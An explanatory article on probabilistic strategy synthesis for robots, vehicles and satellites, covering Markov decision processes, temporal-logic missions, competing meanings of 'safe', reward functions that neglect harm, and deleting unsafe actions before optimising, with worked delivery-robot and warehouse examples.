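# Strategy synthesis that balances mission objectives against safety constraints in dynamic, stochastic environments

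## What does a strategy synthesiser compute, and what can "safe" mean?

Strategy synthesis means automatically computing a decision rule for a machine that has to act under uncertainty, such as a mobile robot, a car, a spacecraft or a team of drones. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, and a precise statement of what the machine must achieve. A program then works out which action to take in each situation in the model. The resulting rule is called a *strategy* (many papers say "policy" or "controller").

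The field grew out of probabilistic model checking, a family of techniques for verifying systems that involve chance. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace these techniques to 1980s algorithms for proving randomised computer programs correct, and describe a clear recent shift towards synthesis, most visible in robotics. In one project they cite, software recomputed strategies for mobile robots in offices and care homes as the map of the building changed. Another planned routes for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, and its strategies outperformed the existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial.

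*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines verification as showing that a requirement holds under *every* strategy, and synthesis as finding *some* strategy under which it holds. A synthesised guarantee therefore applies only to that strategy, in the world the model describes, and only to the requirement as written. A requirement that concerns only time, for example, gives no guarantee about anything else.

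### States, actions and chance

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states with one starting state, a set of actions the agent can choose from in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' example, a robot moves over a grid of six cells. When it tries to go east from one of them, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. Labels such as "goal" and "hazard" mark the cells that matter. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects the future, such as how much battery charge is left.

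As an invented example, a delivery robot is at a depot with a parcel. A short route takes 4 minutes and has a 2% chance of a collision. A long route takes 7 minutes and has a 0.1% chance. The robot can also wait at the depot in one-minute steps, without risk. As an MDP, this has three states (depot, delivered, collided) and three actions, all available only at the depot. The short route leads to "delivered" with probability 0.98 and to "collided" with probability 0.02. A *run* is one complete sequence of states and actions, and here it ends with a delivery or a collision.

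In general, a strategy maps the history of the run so far to a probability distribution over the available actions, so it can use memory and randomness. Neither helps with the most common tasks, such as reaching a target with the highest possible probability or at the lowest expected cost. One fixed action per state is enough for these, so a strategy for a thousand states is a table of a thousand actions.

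Costs are numbers attached to states or actions that measure, for example, time, energy or money. They add up along a run, and the total varies from run to run by chance. Synthesisers therefore usually work with the *expected cost*, the probability-weighted average of the total over all runs. No single run has to match this average. For example, a strategy with an expected cost of ten minutes may take five minutes half the time and fifteen the other half.

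### One step of value iteration

Several methods find the best strategy for an MDP, linear programming among them, but the tools mostly rely on value iteration. It keeps one number for each state, the current estimate of the cost still to come, and improves all the estimates by looking a single action ahead:

new V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ given s and a) × old V(s′) ]

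The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the synthesiser adds the immediate cost to the average estimate for the states the action may lead to, then keeps the action with the lowest total.

The grid robot's eastward move shows how chance affects the calculation. Each attempt has a 60% chance of reaching the next cell and a 40% chance of leaving the robot where it is. To find the expected number of steps to the next cell, we start from an estimate of zero everywhere. The first round gives 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 1. The second round applies the 40% chance of staying put to that first estimate, which gives 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. The third gives 1.56, and the estimates approach 1/0.6, or about 1.67 steps.

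For the delivery robot, let the cost be the minutes until the run ends, and let each route take its full time however it ends. The first round then compares three sums:

- short route: 4 + 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0 = 4
- long route: 7 + 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 7
- wait: 1 + 0 = 1

Waiting looks quickest only because the depot's own estimate is still the initial zero. Over the next rounds that estimate rises to 2, 3 and then 4. It stops at 4 because waiting another minute would bring the total to 5. The minimum is 4 minutes, and the strategy that achieves it takes the short route.

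Here the iteration reaches the exact answer. In larger models it often only approaches it, and the usual method of stopping when the values barely change does not bound the remaining error. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to variants with guaranteed accuracy, which matters when the value being computed is the probability of an accident.

### From a mission to an automaton

"Reach the customer" names a set of target states and needs no further machinery. Most missions also involve order, repetition and prohibition, and for these engineers use temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. Its most common form, linear temporal logic or LTL, starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and combines them with *and*, *or*, *not* and a few operators:

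- X a: a holds at the next step
- a U b: b holds at some point, and a holds until then
- F a: a holds eventually
- G a: a holds always

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) write in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that "F expresses reachability and G safety". The operators nest, so GF a means that a happens again and again, and G(a → F b) means that a response b follows every request a.

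Such formulas are easy to get wrong. In the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues, a robot has to survey a kitchen periodically, visit the meeting room after each kitchen visit, recharge, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. They print the last requirement as ¬G epoxy, which by their own definitions means "not always on the epoxy". A robot can satisfy that by being off the epoxy just once. The requirement they describe in words is G ¬epoxy, "always off the epoxy". A synthesiser cannot catch the mistake, because both formulas are well formed.

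When the model is probabilistic, the formula is placed inside a probability operator. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example P≥0.8[F≤10 goal], which requires the robot to reach its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8. Another of their queries, Pmax=?[¬hazard U goal], returns the highest probability with which any strategy can reach the goal without first touching the hazard.

A formula describes a whole run, while value iteration works on single states, so the synthesiser turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the label of each state the robot passes through and tracks the mission's progress. Suppose the delivery robot must fetch the parcel from a store and then take it to the customer, without a collision on the way. As a formula, this is ¬collision U (store ∧ (¬collision U customer)). If no place carries two of these labels, four automaton states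 are enough: "nothing fetched", "parcel on board", "done" and "failed". The label "store" moves the automaton from the first state to the second, "customer" moves it from the second to "done", and "collision" moves it from either of the first two to "failed".

This mission is *co-safe*, which means that a finite part of the run is enough to establish that it has succeeded. The accepting states are therefore absorbing (*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, 2026), so once the automaton reaches "done", it stays there whatever happens later.

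The synthesiser then combines the original model and the automaton into a *product MDP*, whose states are pairs of a place and an automaton state. "In the corridor with nothing fetched" and "in the corridor with the parcel on board" become different states, so the robot can turn towards the store in one and towards the customer in the other. The product preserves the original probabilities. The mission becomes a reachability problem, which is to reach any pair that contains "done", and value iteration applies as before. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) adds that the resulting strategy needs no memory in the product, so in the original model it needs only finite memory to track the current automaton state.

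Pairing each place with each automaton state makes the model larger. A map of 1,000 places and an automaton with four states give up to 4,000 pairs, which is manageable, but the automaton can grow very fast as the formula gets longer. Missions that never finish, such as an endless patrol, need a more elaborate automaton and a search for groups of states in which the robot can remain forever. For full LTL, synthesis takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

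### Chance, opponents, ignorance and change

An "uncertain environment" can mean at least four things, and a guarantee against one of them need not hold against the others.

An ordinary MDP describes *chance with known probabilities*. In this model, the 2% collision risk on the short route is a fact about the world, like the odds of a fair die.

*An opponent*, such as a person who steps into the corridor or another driver, makes choices to which an engineer may be unwilling to assign probabilities. A stochastic game can model these choices. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) presents the turn-based version, in which each decision state belongs to one player, who chooses the move there, and chance then determines the next state. A strategy achieves a requirement only if the requirement holds whatever the other players do. Value iteration still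 applies, with a maximum in the agent's own states and a minimum in the opponent's. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a human operator who decides whether a robot goes east or west, after which the robot decides whether to go slow or fast. Treating people as opponents is a cautious assumption, since few pedestrians try to cause a collision, and it can produce strategies that guard against hostile behaviour that doesn't occur.

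*Unknown probabilities* are a separate problem. If the 2% is an estimate from a hundred trips, the true figure could easily be 1% or 5%. One approach replaces each probability with a range and judges a strategy by its worst case within those ranges. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) handles known and unknown probabilities together. It keeps the known ones in the model and has an imaginary player called nature resolve everything that has none. A strategy counts as reaching probability p only if it does so whatever nature chooses.

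*A world that changes during the mission* is fairly easy to handle if the changes follow a known timetable. The transition probabilities then carry a time index, and the computation works backwards from the end. In the formula of *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025), the value at time t depends on the probabilities at t and the values at t + 1. If the world switches at random between visible modes, such as light and heavy traffic, the mode can become part of the state. The harder cases are hidden modes, which *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses, and changes that nobody has modelled.

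*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation toolkit for changing environments, sorts such problems by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change and whether it can learn the new value. Its example is a robot on a frozen lake that grows more slippery, which changes the probability that the robot moves in the intended direction. The robot may learn that something has changed without learning what, or it may know the new probability but have no time to compute a new strategy. It may also notice nothing and keep following a strategy whose guarantee applied to the less slippery ice.

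All of this assumes the agent knows which state it is in. If its sensors cannot determine the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and memory can matter even for simple goals. Kwiatkowska and colleagues make two cells of their grid indistinguishable. Every memoryless strategy then has probability zero of reaching the goal without touching the hazard, but going east twice and then south has a nonzero probability of doing so. The general problem is undecidable, so tools can only approximate solutions or handle restricted cases.

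Four tools recur in this literature. PRISM, probably the most widely used, checks and synthesises strategies for MDPs written in its own modelling language. PRISM-games extends it to stochastic games. Storm has many of the same functions as PRISM and accepts models in PRISM's language and others. Uppaal Stratego, which is part of UPPAAL 5, generates, optimises and compares strategies for stochastic games with clocks and costs. One example is a cruise control that must keep a safe distance from the car in front.

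### Four meanings of "safe"

Some states are unsafe because they represent a collision or a fall, and we call entering one a violation. In papers, a "safe" strategy may mean any of the following, listed from strongest to weakest as engineers commonly use them.

| Meaning | Condition on the strategy | What it guarantees about a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Never violated | No run that the strategy allows contains a violation | This run stays safe, whatever happens within the model |
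| Violated with probability 0 | P(any violation) = 0 | This run stays safe, apart from outcomes that have probability zero altogether |
| Violated with probability at most δ | P(any violation) ≤ δ | Nothing certain; before the start, the chance of harm is at most δ |
| Few violations on average | E[number of violations] ≤ d | Nothing certain; if d is 1 or more, not even a limit on the chance of harm |

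The first two coincide for safety constraints in a finite MDP, as *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) notes. A run that breaks an "always avoid" rule does so at some definite step, and the finite sequence of events leading to that step has positive probability because each event in it does. So if even one possible run is unsafe, the probability of a violation exceeds zero. The exact probabilities therefore do not matter here, only which outcomes are possible. The same is true of the *safe region*, the set of states from which some strategy can keep the system safe whatever the environment does.

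For missions, by contrast, succeeding with probability 1 is different from succeeding on every possible run. Someone who tosses a fair coin until it shows heads will succeed with probability 1, although an endless run of tails is possible. There can also be missions for which the probability of success can be brought as close to 1 as anyone likes but cannot reach it. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, describe two robots that must get past a guarded door. If both cross at once, they jam and break, and if one crosses while the guard is scanning it, the team has to try again. The robots cannot coordinate their random choices. If each crosses with a small probability ε in every round, the team succeeds with probability 1 − ε, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks but never reaches it. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues also prove that,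 for safety objectives, a team that can make the risk arbitrarily small can also make it zero.

The third meaning of "safe" introduces a tolerance, δ, for violations, and its effect depends on what it covers. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a whole run: the probability that the state stays in the safe set at every step up to a time limit T must be at least 1 − δ. Applying the same tolerance to each step separately is much looser. A 1% chance of violation at each step is compatible with a violation in every run of a hundred steps. Even with a whole-run tolerance, risk accumulates over repeated runs. A robot that meets δ = 0.01 on each of a hundred independent runs may still have a 63% chance of at least one violation among them. The tolerance also does not cap the risk at each moment within a run. Midway through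 an unlucky run, the probability of a violation can be far above δ, and the strategy still satisfies the constraint if such runs are rare enough.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the fourth meaning among the most popular in work on learned strategies. This is partly because an expected number of violations has the same mathematical form as an expected cost, so the same algorithms handle both. It is also the usual limit in a constrained MDP, where one expected quantity is optimised while others stay under limits. However, it limits only the average number of violations. A robot that enters the hazard exactly once in every run would satisfy one of the example requirements of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, which allows at most 1.5 entries on average within 20 steps.

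An average also doesn't show how violations are distributed across runs. Suppose one strategy causes a single violation in half of its runs, and another causes fifty violations in one run out of a hundred. Both average 0.5 violations per run, but the chance that a run contains any violation is 50% under the first and 1% under the second.

Whether the fourth meaning is the weakest depends on the numerical limit chosen. The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, and Wachi and colleagues use this to show that a limit of 0.01 on the expected number implies a limit of 0.01 on the probability. The reverse is not true, since the strategy with fifty violations in one run out of a hundred meets the probability limit but averages 0.5 violations per run. The limit on the average is therefore stricter when both limits are set to the same number, so some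 researchers use it as a cautious substitute for the probability limit, which is hard to handle directly. If the first violation ends the run, as a collision does for the delivery robot, the count is either 0 or 1 and the two conditions are the same.

The implication also requires that every violation count in full, but many learning algorithms discount later violations, multiplying their weight by a factor such as 0.9 for each step that passes. A collision at step 20 then counts as only 0.12 of a collision, so a limit of 0.05 on the discounted total would permit a collision at that step in about 41% of runs.

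## Why can a strategy that saves time or energy be unsafe?

A synthesiser protects against a harm only if an engineer has specified that harm in the problem. Ali, Naeem and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety-Aware Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous System of Systems with UPPAAL* that approaches to strategy synthesis tend to concentrate on resources and "commonly fall short in addressing safety awareness in dynamic and stochastic environments". It is easy to show that saving time or energy can produce an unsafe strategy, but much harder to establish how often researchers overlook the danger.

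### A building site without a safety requirement

The same four researchers, at Mälardalen University in Sweden, had already published a study that fits their own description. *Formal Modeling and Strategy Synthesis for Resource Optimization in System of Systems* (Ali, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) models a construction site where three autonomous machines have to move 1,000 tons of material. A digger excavates the material and piles it up, a loader transfers the pile to a transporter, and the transporter drives to a dumping site and returns for more.

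Each machine is a timed automaton, a set of states plus clocks that track quantities such as elapsed time, pile volume and battery charge. The loader starts only when the pile holds enough for at least two scoops and the transporter is in place. A machine whose battery falls below 20% drives to a shared charging station and waits if another machine is using it.

The choices left open to the strategy mostly concern energy. A machine can keep working or leave early for the charger to avoid a queue, and it can recharge its battery or swap it for a charged spare if one is available. Uppaal Stratego learned how to make these choices by Q-learning, which runs many simulations to estimate the cost still to come for each action in each situation. The objective was to minimise the expected total cost until the mission was complete, over at most 5,000 time units.

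The site took 915 time units to move the material with the learned strategy, 37% less than the 1,455 it took without it. The digger and the loader spent much less time waiting, although the transporter still had some idle periods. The simulation command that Ali and colleagues print specifies a single run, so the 37% seems to come from one run with the strategy and one without, and the average saving could be larger or smaller.

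They neither state nor check any safety property for the site. As an example of how groups of machines can behave unexpectedly, they describe a ground collapse in which each machine makes its own uncoordinated and unsafe attempt to escape, but their model doesn't include a collapse. The 20% rule is presumably there to stop machines from running flat, but no query measures how often a battery runs out on the way to the charger or in the queue. Nothing in the description prevents the digger from digging while the loader works at the same pile, which they list as a collision hazard in their later paper.

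Some of the time saved may come from the overlap, since a digger that keeps digging while the loader is loading will build the next pile sooner. This is a conjecture, because nobody has measured how often the 915-unit strategy brings the two machines together. The later paper compares its safe strategy with runs that follow no learned strategy, so it doesn't test this.

### Hazards that cost nothing

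The construction model has no state for a ground collapse, so no query can show how a strategy would cope with one. The model does record what the digger and the loader are doing, and one more query would give the probability that they work at the pile together. The hazard of crowding at the pile is missing only from the objective, so two strategies with the same objective value count as equally good even if one causes far more collisions.

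*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists checks for reward functions, including whether they omit an outcome that people care about. A reward function is the score that a learning algorithm maximises, equivalent to a cost function with the sign reversed. An omitted outcome does not affect that score. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that earns reward for progress towards its destination but none for its passengers' comfort may learn to accelerate sharply and jerk them about.

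The delivery robot from the previous section shows that indifference can be the better case. Its short route takes 4 minutes with a 2% chance of a collision, its long route 7 minutes with a 0.1% chance, and the cost is the number of minutes until the run ends. Suppose now that a collision on the short route happens halfway and ends the run after 2 minutes instead of 4. The expected cost of that route is then

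0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 2 = 3.96 minutes

so the possibility of a crash has made the route look slightly better. If the chance of a collision rose to 50%, the expected cost would fall to 3 minutes.

Counting the minutes until *delivery* doesn't fix this. A robot that collides never delivers, so any route with some chance of a collision has an infinite expected delivery time. Both routes get the same score, so the synthesiser can't rank them.

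A planner can be safe even if its cost function has no term for harm, because engineers can also put safety into the constraints or leave it to a separate system that steers each robot around obstacles. The cost function in *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) has four terms, none of which measures harm: the time at which the last robot finishes, delays past deadlines, time that robots spend waiting for each other, and teams that are smaller than ideal.

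### Averages and lost margins

Suppose the engineer notices the problem and adds a penalty of 100 minutes for each collision to account for repairs. The short route now has an expected total of 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 6 minutes, and the long route 7 + 0.001 × 100 = 7.1 minutes, so the strategy still takes the short route.

Out of a hundred deliveries on the short route, about 98 count as 4 minutes and two count as 104, for an average of about 6. A synthesiser that minimises expected cost therefore treats this route the same as one that always takes 6 minutes and never causes a collision. Over 10,000 deliveries, the short route leads to about 200 collisions and the long one to about 10.

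Optimisation also tends to remove safety margins. The shortest path around a set of obstacles touches their corners, because any gap would make it longer. This is harmless in a model where the robot follows its path exactly, but a real robot can drift by a few centimetres and hit a corner. A person drawing the path by hand would probably leave some room without thinking about it, but an optimiser leaves room only if the model rewards or requires it.

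Spacecraft fuel is another example. In *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations*, Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) plan orbit-raising manoeuvres for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure the Earth's gravity field. They write that the best way to prolong such a mission is generally a single continuous burn that uses all the remaining fuel. The satellites would then have no fuel left to dodge debris or adapt to a new plan. A fuel reserve is useful in a model only if the model includes the events that the reserve is for. Rommel and colleagues list several events that a planner could add, including collision warnings, fuel leaks and unreliable thrust, but for GRACE-FO they include only unreliable thrust. They set no fuel aside for avoiding collisions because the original mission design did not.

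Some ways of saving energy can make a robot safer. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (Gupta, 2025) reviewed 79 studies published between 2020 and 2024, 55 of which saved energy by optimising the robot's motion, typically through lower speeds, smoother paths and fewer turns. A slower robot usually does less damage when it hits something. Other savings can reduce safety margins. For example, updating sensors less often saves energy but may leave the robot less certain of where it is, and aggressive energy saving can make its movements oscillate.

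### The price of a collision

The charge of 100 minutes was too low to change the delivery robot's route. To find out what would be high enough, let a collision cost *c* minutes:

- short route: 4 + 0.02*c*
- long route: 7 + 0.001*c*

The short route saves 3 minutes but adds 0.019 to the collision risk. With a collision penalty of *c* minutes, the long route has the lower expected total when 0.019*c* is greater than 3, so *c* has to exceed 3/0.019, or about 158 minutes. The robot therefore always takes the short route when the penalty is 157 minutes and always takes the long one when it is 159.

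The threshold changes with conditions in the environment. If congestion lengthens the long route to 12 minutes, the short route saves 8 minutes and the threshold rises to 8/0.019, or about 421 minutes. A robot with a collision penalty of 200 minutes would then take the safer route on a quiet day and the riskier one on a busy day, even though nobody decided that collisions matter less on busy days. An error in the estimated risk also shifts the threshold. If the short route's true collision risk is 1%, the threshold is 3/0.009, or about 333 minutes.

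A collision penalty also doesn't limit how much risk a robot will take. Even with a penalty of 1,000 minutes per collision, a robot would take a 4-minute route with a 10% chance of a collision if the only safe alternative took two hours, because 4 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 104 minutes is less than 120. An infinite penalty doesn't solve this, because it makes the expected total infinite for both of the original routes again.

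Some trade-off between harm and other costs is hard to avoid, because almost every journey carries some risk. Knox and colleagues accept that a car that saves fuel might in principle be slow to accelerate out of the way of a collision, but they note that a correctly weighted fuel cost should have a negligible effect on how often the car crashes. Finding the right weight is difficult, and they developed two tests that show how far published weights were from it.

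One study collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, examined ten closely, and was able to calculate scores from the reward functions of nine. The first test compared the scores for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

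The second test asks how much risk a reward function tolerates. It looks for the success probability *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

score(parked) = *p* × score(success) + (1 − *p*) × score(crash)

In an invented example, a successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −90. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score at *p* = 0.9, so a car that crashes on every twentieth trip scores higher than one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points of nine published functions into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would score at least as well as a parked one.

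These were research projects, and one of the nine concerned a racing video game, to which real-world safety standards hardly apply. Lenient penalties may also help during training. A learner that starts out driving badly may discover that it can best avoid a heavy collision penalty by never moving, and then stop improving. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably good strategy, or begin with a small penalty and gradually raise it to its proper value. In practice, designers seem to have adjusted their functions until the results looked right. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the weights or terms by trial and error.

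Terms meant to encourage careful driving can also make a car less safe. One of the surveyed functions penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Hand-set penalties remained in use after the 2021 survey. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common safety reward as a manually chosen, fixed negative number for any collision. This penalizes a low-speed bump as heavily as hitting pedestrians at high speed, and it does not penalize a near miss at all. Some designers scale the penalty with the damage or the car's speed at impact, which at least ranks collisions by severity. The review also notes that the main safety standards for road vehicles do not define safety in a form that a designer could turn into a reward function.

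### Optimising first and checking afterwards

An engineer can also define a proper safety constraint but check it only at the end of planning. Rommel and colleagues plan the GRACE-FO mission this way, although their abstract says that the method "strictly enforces safety constraints".

The two satellites went into orbit in May 2018. Air drag gradually pulls them down, faster when the Sun is active, because solar radiation heats and expands the upper atmosphere. Denser air also makes the gravity measurements worse. The planner has to decide when to use fuel to raise the orbit, without knowing how active the Sun will be.

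In the MDP, a state consists of the altitude (1,500 bands between 300 and 500 km), the remaining fuel (500 levels) and the time since the last manoeuvre. Each month the planner can do nothing or raise the orbit by one of several amounts. The mission starts at 490 km with 5 kg of fuel and runs until December 2029. The reward grows with altitude and shrinks near resonant orbits, where the satellites keep retracing the same path over the ground. Manoeuvres must be at least three months apart, and the satellites must never drop below 300 km. The probability of meeting both safety requirements must be at least 1 − δ.

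Rommel and colleagues first compute the strategy with the highest expected reward, ignoring the probability constraint. They then calculate how likely that strategy is to meet the requirements, and accept it if the probability is high enough. An accepted strategy is also the best of the safe ones, since no other strategy has a higher expected reward. If the strategy fails, the procedure has no next step. For example, the delivery robot's fastest strategy has a 2% risk of collision, so it would fail under a 1% limit. The long route would meet that limit easily, but the procedure would not find it because it checks only the fastest strategy.

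The formula they print for the check has a further problem. For any state that is neither already unsafe nor certain to stay safe, the safety value V at time step h is

V(s, h) = maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ given s, a and h) × V(s′, h + 1)

This formula gives the highest safety probability that *any* strategy could achieve, because its maximum runs over all available actions. The accompanying text says that it evaluates the strategy from the first step, but the maximum includes actions that strategy would never take. To evaluate that strategy, the formula should use the strategy's own action in each state and have no maximum.

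The delivery robot's fastest strategy is safe with probability 0.98, but the printed formula would return at least 0.999 because the robot could have taken the long route. If the risk limit were 1%, the check would approve this strategy even though its risk is 2%. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since Rommel and colleagues say their plotted results follow the chosen strategy.

In those results, when solar activity follows its expected course, the altitude stays safely above the limit and ends slightly below 450 km. When solar activity and the outcome of each burn are uncertain, the final altitude ranges from below 300 km to 475 km, with an average of 410 km. Rommel and colleagues acknowledge that an average well above the limit does not guarantee safety, and some of these trajectories seem to violate the limit. Their safety check then gives an almost zero probability that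 the satellites fall below 300 km and a 95% chance that they finish above 425 km.

These numbers cannot all describe the same distribution. If 95% of outcomes are above 425 km and nearly all the rest are above 300 km, the average must be at least 0.95 × 425 + 0.05 × 300, or about 419 km. The 410 km figure may come from a comparison of best, worst and average scenarios that ignores how likely each one is. The published distribution also covers only the altitude at the end of the mission, but the requirement applies throughout.

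Even so, the satellite strategy is plausibly safe, because the mission rewards higher orbits, which produce better data and are further from the 300 km limit. A strategy that ignores the limit would therefore still tend to keep the satellite away from it. The spacing rule doesn't depend on the final check either, since the model enforces it by tracking the time since the last manoeuvre. On the construction site, however, working faster may well bring the machines closer together, so an optimal strategy there could easily fail a safety check.

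### How common is the neglect?

Ali and colleagues state that synthesis approaches commonly fall short on safety, but they cite one source, a 2015 paper by Lahijanian and colleagues about planning for robots that can complete only part of their task. A paper about one planning problem cannot establish what is common across a whole field.

Some independent support comes from a project summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The project, in Liverpool, won funding under a 2016 call. According to the summary, one shortcoming of early techniques is that they analyse functional properties, such as safety, in isolation from goals such as response time and energy use. This criticism is milder, since it implies that researchers did study safety, only separately. It also comes from a project description, which has to explain why the work is needed.

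By contrast, *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024), which the construction-site study cites, reviews a large body of work that starts from safety, covering both stochastic and deterministic models. Methods for handling several objectives at once in an MDP, of which safety can be one, were established by 2007, and *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017) describes a tool that applies them to stochastic games. Since 2015, Uppaal Stratego, the tool behind the 37% saving, has been able to compute a safe strategy first and then optimise within it. Ali and colleagues could have added a safety requirement to their resource study without changing tools.

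No one seems to have counted how many planning studies in a representative sample include a safety requirement, though two surveys come close. Such a count would be needed to settle how often studies neglect safety.

Gupta's review of energy efficiency records the main quality that researchers weighed against energy in each of 79 studies. This was performance, such as speed or throughput, in 74 studies, accuracy in three and stability in two. The coding scheme included a "safety/stability" category, but the results include no trade-off between energy and safety.

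The review suggests that researchers who study how to save energy rarely make the effect on safety their main question, but it is not strong evidence that they neglect safety. Each study received only one label, so a study that traded speed against energy while keeping a strict safety distance would count under performance. A language model assigned the labels, and people audited about 10% of its work. The review also included only studies whose central concern was energy, so it provides little evidence about planning in general. Some of these studies clearly did consider safety, since one has "Collision-Free Navigation" in its title and another has "Obstacle Avoidance".

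The other survey, *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), covers what engineers ask robots to do. It extracted 245 mission requirements from 306 robotics papers from 2013 to 2017 and sorted them into recurring patterns. Avoidance is one of the three main groups, alongside movement and reactions to events, so requirements to stay away from something were evidently familiar. The survey also examined 1,216 temporal-logic specifications from existing robot applications. Only 21 of these, fewer than 2%, matched the plain form "always avoid this" or "this must always hold", while 318 had the form of an immediate reaction to an event.

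The 2% doesn't measure how many specifications concern safety, because a requirement's form doesn't reveal its purpose. "Stop as soon as a person comes near" is a safety rule in the form of a reaction. One of Menghi and colleagues' examples of avoidance is a cleaning robot that stays out of rooms it has already cleaned, which only saves time. Opinions from practice are slightly more direct evidence of which requirements matter for safety. Experts who assessed the patterns in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) identified the keep-out zone, an area that a robot must not enter, as especially important for safety systems.

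Planners differ widely in how they treat safety. *MOAR Planner* (2026), which concerns drones that inspect infrastructure, reviews earlier work and reports that many approaches optimise path length. It also describes approaches that combine travel time with collision risk, or that minimise one quantity and add a safety distance as a constraint. *UAV-UGV Cooperative Trajectory Optimization and Task Allocation for Medical Rescue Tasks* (2025) minimises the time that a team of drones and ground vehicles needs for a rescue mission, but it does not neglect safety, because it always requires their planned paths to be free of collisions with obstacles and other vehicles.

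A collision-free plan can still end in a collision, because wind can push a drone off its path or a person can walk into that path. Ali and colleagues limit their criticism to dynamic and stochastic environments, and it may well be fair for planners that check only the intended path. It is much less convincing for strategy synthesis, where models include chance and opponents, and where tools for safety constraints have been available for more than a decade.

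## Can unsafe actions be removed before anything is optimised?

They can, as long as the model offers some way to avoid the harm with certainty. The synthesiser first finds the actions that keep the machine out of danger whatever happens next, and deletes all the others. It then looks for the most efficient way to complete the mission. Every strategy the optimiser can choose is therefore safe, whereas the satellite planners in the previous section optimised first and checked afterwards, so they had no next step if the check failed. The method is overly cautious, because it deletes an action that causes harm once in a million tries along with one that causes harm every time.

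### Deleting states until nothing changes

In the first step, the synthesiser ignores probabilities and assumes that each action will have its worst possible outcome. As the first section showed, this is exact for a rule such as "never collide".

Let X be the set of states that are not themselves violations. In some of these states every action might lead to a violation, so the synthesiser deletes them. This can leave other states with no safe action, because each of their actions might lead to a state that has just gone. The synthesiser deletes those too, and repeats until a round deletes nothing. The remaining set W is the safe region, the largest set that satisfies

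W = X ∩ {s : some action in s has all its possible next states in W}

If a person or another vehicle moves in state s, every move available there must lead into W. W must be the largest set that satisfies the equation, because the empty set also satisfies it. Mathematicians call W a greatest fixed point, since putting W into the right-hand side gives W back. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) note in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* that computing W takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model.

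In an invented example, a warehouse robot has to get from a dock to a shelf, where it stays. It must never fall off a ledge beside the ramp.

| State | Action | Minutes | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | take the ramp | 1 | ramp |
| Dock | take the corridor | 1 | corridor |
| Ramp | climb | 1 | shelf (90%), ledge (10%) |
| Ledge | reverse | 1 | ramp (99%), fallen (1%) |
| Corridor | drive through | 2 | shelf (80%), corridor (20%) |
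| Corridor | go round | 3 | shelf |

The first round deletes the ledge, because its only action might end in a fall. The second deletes the ramp, because climbing might lead to the ledge. The third deletes nothing, because the dock has lost one action but still has the one that leads to the corridor. The safe region is therefore the dock, the corridor and the shelf.

The synthesiser now keeps every action that is certain to stay inside this region, which leaves one action at the dock and two in the corridor. A strategy that allows a set of actions in each state, rather than just one, is called *permissive*. This one is as permissive as a safe strategy can be, because any other action might lead to a state from which no strategy can guarantee safety. The optimiser can therefore still reach every safe strategy, including the best one.

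In the corridor, driving through takes 2/0.8 = 2.5 minutes on average and going round takes 3, so the optimiser picks driving through, and the whole trip averages 3.5 minutes. Without the deletion step, the robot would take the ramp, average about 2.2 minutes and fall about once in 900 trips. Ruling out the fall entirely adds about 1.3 minutes to the average trip.

Staying in the safe region does not guarantee that the robot completes its mission. If the robot could also wait at the dock, no round of deletion would remove that action, and the robot could stay safe by waiting forever. The second step has to ensure progress, which it does by assigning endless waiting an infinite cost.

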